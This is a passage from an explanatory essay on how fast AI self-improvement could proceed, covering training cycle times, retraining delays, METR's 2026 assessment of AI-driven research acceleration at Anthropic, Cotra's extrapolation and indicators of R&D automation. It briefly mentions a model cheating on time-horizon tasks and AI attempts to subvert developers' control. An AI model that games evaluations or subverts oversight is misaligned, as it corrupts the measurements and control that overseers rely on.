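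In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion, but he warns in his paper that a steady speed-up could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and progress never accelerated again, it would be much like an explosion for people trying to keep up. Each year would bring progress that used to take a decade, so by the end of a year-long safety test, the system tested would be ten years out of date by the old pace.

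### How long real cycles take

The parts of an AI system have very different cycle times.

| What the cycle improves | Time for one round |
|---|---|
| The software around an agent | Seconds to hours |
| An existing model, through post-training | A week or more |
| A new frontier model, through pre-training | About three months or more |
| The number of chips | Years |
| The technology for making chips | Up to decades |

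The Darwin Gödel Machine ran 80 rounds in about two weeks, or roughly four hours per round. A-Evolve-Training took several weeks to run four rounds of post-training on a medium-sized model. Ord's example of a cycle lasting decades is developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on today's chips.

The shortest cycles improve only a small part of the system. An agent that repeatedly rewrites its own tools may find some gains in an afternoon, but Ord thinks it would very probably run out of them if the model inside it stayed the same. To keep improving, it would need a better model, and the cycle would then include training one.

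New hardware takes too long to build to contribute much to an intelligence explosion lasting months. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in the scale of a company's compute adds about a year to the time needed to build it. If OpenAI's stock of compute kept growing at its recent rate, it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but these longer lead times would delay that until about 2035.

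Training runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI finds that the time spent training frontier language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. There is an economic limit to this, because a company that starts later can use better algorithms and chips. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing per dollar, the longest worthwhile run is

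1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.71 years

or about 8.6 months. On the recent trend, training runs would reach that length around 2027.

If software progress became ten times as fast, the same calculation would give a limit of about one month. A model trained for three months would be based on badly outdated methods by the time it was finished. Fast progress would therefore push companies towards shorter runs, although each run would then use less compute.

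### Retraining from scratch

An improved training method doesn't help with research until somebody trains a model with it. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimates how much this retraining would slow self-improvement. He calls it a rough research note.

Davidson starts from a median estimate that software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of improvement doubles. For the whole cycle to take half as long, training time also has to halve. A company can halve it by using a sixth doubling to train an equally good model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so he estimates that acceleration takes about 20% longer.

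The delay from retraining matters more when acceleration would otherwise be faster. In Chan and colleagues' example, the pace of progress doubles after only about 2.6 doublings. Adding one more doubling for retraining increases the time until progress is ten times as fast from 17 months to about 23.

These figures assume that companies shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up. Davidson also modelled a sudden start, in which AI research becomes fully automated while training runs are still long. In this scenario, algorithms initially double in efficiency about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as when he wrote. In the version with retraining, half the compute goes to research and half to continually updating the AI model. The table shows how many months pass before modelled software quality becomes infinite.

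| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | – | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining roughly doubles the time an intelligence explosion takes if the first training run lasts 30 days, and triples it if the run lasts 100. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless companies have already cut training runs to a month or less, or the AI systems can improve a great deal without retraining.

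The analysis assumes that companies can turn efficiency gains into shorter training runs. Trammell's point about serial depth makes this less certain, because a method that needs fewer calculations in total may still have to do just as many one after another.

Some evidence supports the second exception. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques such as giving a model tools, prompting it better and choosing the best of several answers. Most of them improved test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning a model to use such techniques typically took less than 1% of the compute used in its original training.

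If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a fivefold gain is worth about a year and a half of progress. But Davidson and colleagues didn't run their own experiments. Different techniques also helped with different tasks, so a company couldn't expect to multiply the gains together, and today's models already include many of these improvements. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training would limit an explosion, and that it is unclear how much workarounds could help.

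### What an explosion within months, weeks or days would require

We can make the time spans concrete by asking what it would take to fit three years of software progress into each. At the rate Chan and colleagues use, efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, so three years of progress is eight doublings, or a 256-fold gain.

| Three years of software progress in | Average time per doubling | Cycles that would fit |
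|---|---|---|
| Six months | 23 days | One or two large training runs at today's length, and many rounds of post-training |
| Three weeks | 2.6 days | A few rounds of post-training, and many changes to agent software |
| Three days | 9 hours | Changes to agent software, and small experiments |

For an explosion to happen within months, AI would have to do nearly all the research, including choosing the experiments. Small experiments would have to predict the results of large training runs well enough, and those runs would have to take about a month, unless post-training could supply most of the gains. Each of these conditions is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that they would all be met at the same time.

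Rapid software progress would not necessarily require an r above 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden assume that full automation would immediately make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. At a constant eight times today's pace, three years of progress would take four and a half months. If r were instead 0.7 and each doubling took 23% longer than the last, the eight doublings in those three years of progress would take about ten months from the same starting pace, before allowing for retraining. The size of the initial jump could therefore matter as much as r. But compute limits that jump, and in the formula with equal weights, an eightfold jump requires a σ above 0.75, even with unlimited labour.

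For an explosion to happen within weeks, companies would have to either train frontier models in days or do almost no retraining. Cutting a 100-day run to two days on the same chips would require a 50-fold gain in efficiency, used entirely to shorten training, and few enough sequential steps to finish in that time. Without retraining, most of the 256-fold gain would have to come from post-training and better agent software, which is far more than Davidson and colleagues found for individual techniques. Experiments would also have to produce reliable results within hours.

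A period of very rapid progress lasting only weeks is more plausible as the end of a longer acceleration. In Chan and colleagues' example, the first nine doublings take 17 months, and the next eight would take only about six weeks. People might therefore see more than a year of increasingly rapid progress before the fastest period began. A minimum generation time could stop the acceleration before it reached that period.

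An intelligence explosion within days would leave no time for a large training run, human review or most experiments. Even Byrnes's fastest case takes a couple of weeks, and it assumes a new method that needs very little compute and reaches superintelligence in a single training run. To get there in days, a company would need a method like that with training runs several times shorter, or an existing system that could make itself vastly more capable by rewriting the software around it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents made much smaller gains from two weeks of such rewriting.

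## What has been measured inside AI companies

AI companies hold most of the evidence on how fast self-improvement could go. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine some of its internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, but the public can check only part of the evidence.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on work between 12 August and 29 October by a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa's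 *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR never asked to try the unreleased models.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. It dated unreleased models from the day most employees could use them.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
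| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range below it matters more because it shows how the estimate changes when METR makes different assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The overall judgement also draws on evidence that METR couldn't publish, and not everyone on the team agreed with the judgement.

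A single jump could look like a faster pace. Suppose scores normally rise by 15 points a year, and one unusually large model adds another 14 at once. Scores would rise by 29 points that year, almost twice the usual amount, and then go back to rising by 15. The obvious candidate is Claude Mythos, which belongs to a family of larger models than Opus. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the released models alone could support this explanation, but points out that the unreleased ones don't fit it. In *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards, and found that this also fits quite well. So some of the 1.9-fold speedup may be temporary, but probably not all of it.

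The index also measures something narrower than the headlines suggested. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, and how far the gains extend to open-ended work is uncertain. The best models also already solve most of the benchmark tasks, so further gains are harder to see.

Revenue doesn't depend on benchmarks, but it has other problems. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first months of 2026. Much of this acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing about 10-fold a year and OpenAI 3- to 4-fold.

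### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times its original level without AI.

METR based this guess partly on ruling out another explanation, since it is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. It also drew on what staff said, though they had no consensus. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025 and that AI became the main cause during 2026. The rest of its reasoning depends on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders cannot reconstruct why it chose 80% rather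 than 50% or 95%.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that METR's figure leaves out the compute used for experiments, which is separate from the compute used for training. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

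If labour and research compute both triple, progress becomes three times as fast, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If AI supplied 80% of the extra labour, it would account for 44% of the total gain. Tadepalli estimates AI's share at below 50%, but he infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives.

The two estimates partly answer different questions. If Anthropic devoted more chips to experiments because AI had made those experiments worth running, AI was still the underlying reason for the speed-up. But Tadepalli's lower share is more relevant for predicting a software intelligence explosion, where the stock of chips hardly grows.

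### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR quotes the company as saying it was protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, forecasts, and details of possible bottlenecks.

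The most serious omission is probably the evidence on bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. If that is right, the compute shortages that many economists expect are still some way off. But readers can't check this finding, because they can't see which bottlenecks METR considered or how it ruled them out.

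METR has criticised Anthropic before. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR also disclosed that one member of the new assessment's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict checked the person's work. It disclosed, too, that Anthropic called off a planned check of how the company divides compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

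Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster.

### Code, working speed and progress

AI companies publish several numbers that are easy to mistake for the rate of progress. These are the main ones for Anthropic:

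| Quantity | Anthropic's figure |
|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | Over 80% |
| Share of research work that AI completes with only high-level supervision | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August |
| How much faster staff think they work with AI | About 12 times |
| How much faster the models improve | About 2 times, by METR's estimate |

A ten-day project might consist of four days of coding, four days waiting for a training run, and two days of planning and interpreting the results. If AI writes 80% of the code and makes the coding ten times as fast, the coding takes 0.4 days and the whole project takes 6.4, which is about 1.6 times as fast as before. This might speed up the improvement of the company's models by less than that if the extra experiments are less promising than the old ones, or by more if researchers use the time they save to run several projects at once.

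The share of code written by AI is the weakest of these measures, because it could reach 80% without saving any time if people took as long to check the code as they once took to write it. The share of work done with little supervision is a better measure of automation, and a rise from 1% to 26% in five months is very fast, but it doesn't show how valuable the work was. The forecaster Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work AI has already taken on.

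The figure of 12 comes from informal Slack polls in which employees used emoji reactions to vote on how much the best internal model sped up their own work. METR treats it as very loose evidence. In its May review, METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that people find it hard to judge such speed-ups accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer in that survey as a "no".

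OpenAI has published similar figures about its own research. Its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do, according to *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026). That figure could overstate the agents' contribution, because they may do a lot of work that nobody would have paid a person to do. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise by less than its measures of coding and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks. It still thinks agents are meaningfully speeding up research, and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

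In November, OpenAI published a second report that covers how much researchers use agents, how they spend their time, how many experiments they run, and how capable the resulting models are. It includes OpenAI's own version of the capabilities index. Publishing these measurements together is much more useful than publishing any one of them, because outsiders can see whether a rise in activity leads to better models.

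### Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence

Ajeya Cotra works at METR, though she took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if models are improving twice as fast, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than that. Her reasoning goes like this:

1. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Cotra's range is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
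2. Finding better algorithms takes labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour. A speed-up of 2 to 3 then requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the gain has to be about tenfold.

She means that each researcher gets ten days of work done in a day, and she doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this by hiring more people, however many it hired. The result is close to the 12-fold gain that employees report, but the polls are too imprecise for the match to be strong evidence. The second step also assumes that Anthropic's research compute did not grow faster than before. If Anthropic had twice as much compute as the old trend predicted, the labour required would be half as large.

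Cotra then supposes that the speed-up compounds as the models improve. She says that a naive extrapolation from this leads to superintelligence within a year.

The conclusion depends heavily on how much faster the pace gets. If it stays at twice the old rate, the next year will bring two years of progress. If it doubles again after six months, the year will bring three. If it doubles every three months, the four quarters will bring 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 years of progress, or 7.5 in total. Only the last case looks much like an explosion, and nobody knows whether 7.5 years of progress at the old rate would be enough for superintelligence. METR's public data cover about one year of faster progress and are a poor guide to whether the pace is still rising.

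Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that are easy to run together. He now expects AI to automate all AI research much sooner than he did, but he has become only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. He considers each link in the loop:

- **From better models to more research labour.** This link is much stronger than he thought, since a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in useful labour.
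- **From more labour to more research.** He has changed his mind only slightly. Progress has roughly doubled in speed without running short of compute, which rules out the most pessimistic economic models, but compute could still become a bottleneck a bit later.
- **From more research to better models.** This link may also be stronger than he thought, because some of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning.

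The second point leaves much open about how easily labour can replace compute. In the formula for replacing one with the other, if the two start with equal weight, labour alone can't produce a threefold speed-up when the elasticity, σ, is below about 0.61. Davidson estimated σ at 0.83 to 1, so the evidence rules out only values he already thought too low and doesn't narrow the range he thought likely. He adds that it is still unclear how much algorithmic progress depends on ever larger training runs.

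It is reasonable to take the acceleration seriously, but the one-year date much less so. Forecasters underestimated the recent speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, for example, Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times the usual pace this year. But Cotra's date requires the speed-up to keep compounding even on tasks that AI still does badly, such as judging and developing original research ideas. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

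### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, the company meets it when two things are true:

1. It observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
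2. This is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had significantly sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

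By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks the company has already met it. METR's central estimate supports Cotra's view, especially since the policy counts acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as what it has observed, and AI need only be a plausible cause.

METR's choice of baseline may have inflated the ratio. The policy compares today's pace with the fastest sustained rate of the past, but METR compared it with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been slow for Anthropic. The second condition is also less clearly met if research compute explains as much as Tadepalli thinks. Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold or is very close to it. There isn't enough public evidence to tell which, but the difference between a ratio of 1.9 and 2.1 has little bearing on the actual risk.

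### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, doesn't require access to an AI company. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds 50% of the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. In a November 2026 report on the abilities that matter most for AI research, METR found that time horizons on its largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

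METR earlier estimated a doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. The new rate is about 10-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about a January 2026 update to the measure, had already reported roughly that rate and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of compute spending. The slowdown had not appeared by November.

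If the trend continues from the current 27 hours, models will reach 40 hours in about two months, a month of full-time work in about nine months, and a year of full-time work in a little under two years. Forty hours is one of the milestones in Field and colleagues' interviews.

A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, so a company can't hand it one and count on getting it back finished. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends for deciding how much work to delegate without review. Both horizons come from a curve that METR fits to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. If the odds of success halved each time the task length doubled, a model with even odds at 27 hours would have odds of 2 to 1 at 13.5 hours and 4 to 1, or 80%, at just under 7 hours.

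Longer horizons are also harder to measure. METR needs tasks that take people days, and it has to find or pay people who can do them. The January update increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to only 31. The tasks have checkable answers, whereas research projects often have no agreed test of success. Cheating can also distort the results, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Time horizons show how quickly AI is gaining the ability to do long technical tasks, but they can't show how much faster a company's research goes as a result.

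### Which indicators companies publish

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 indicators of how far AI has automated research and how this affects progress and oversight. It recommends using several together, because each is misleading alone. For example, greater use of AI in high-stakes decisions would be more worrying if people were also finding more defects in its work. The table shows some of the indicators and the information now available.

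| Indicator | What is public |
|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Many results, including RSI Bench and METR's time horizons |
| Randomised comparisons of people and AI | A METR trial with open-source developers |
| Staff surveys | Anthropic's polls and OpenAI's account of its researchers' views |
| How researchers spend their time | OpenAI's November report |
| Spending on computing compared with staff | Partly covered by OpenAI's figures on agent use and labour costs |
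| AI use in high-stakes decisions | OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities and decide on releases |
| Attempts by AI to subvert its developers' control | OpenAI's reports on individual incidents |
| How companies divide their compute | Mostly outside estimates |

The first few rows cover how capable AI is and how much people use it, which companies have most reason to advertise. Information about oversight is less complete. Chan, Padarath and colleagues particularly want companies to compare how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up everything else, because safety is harder to measure and so may be harder to automate.

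The most important missing data for questions about speed is how companies divide their compute. Figures for Anthropic's research compute before and after October 2025 would help a great deal in deciding between METR's 80% and Tadepalli's estimate of less than half. Chan, Padarath and colleagues list the division of compute among the easier indicators for a company to track. They suggest that governments collect it confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals, which would largely answer Anthropic's objection that the details could help its competitors.
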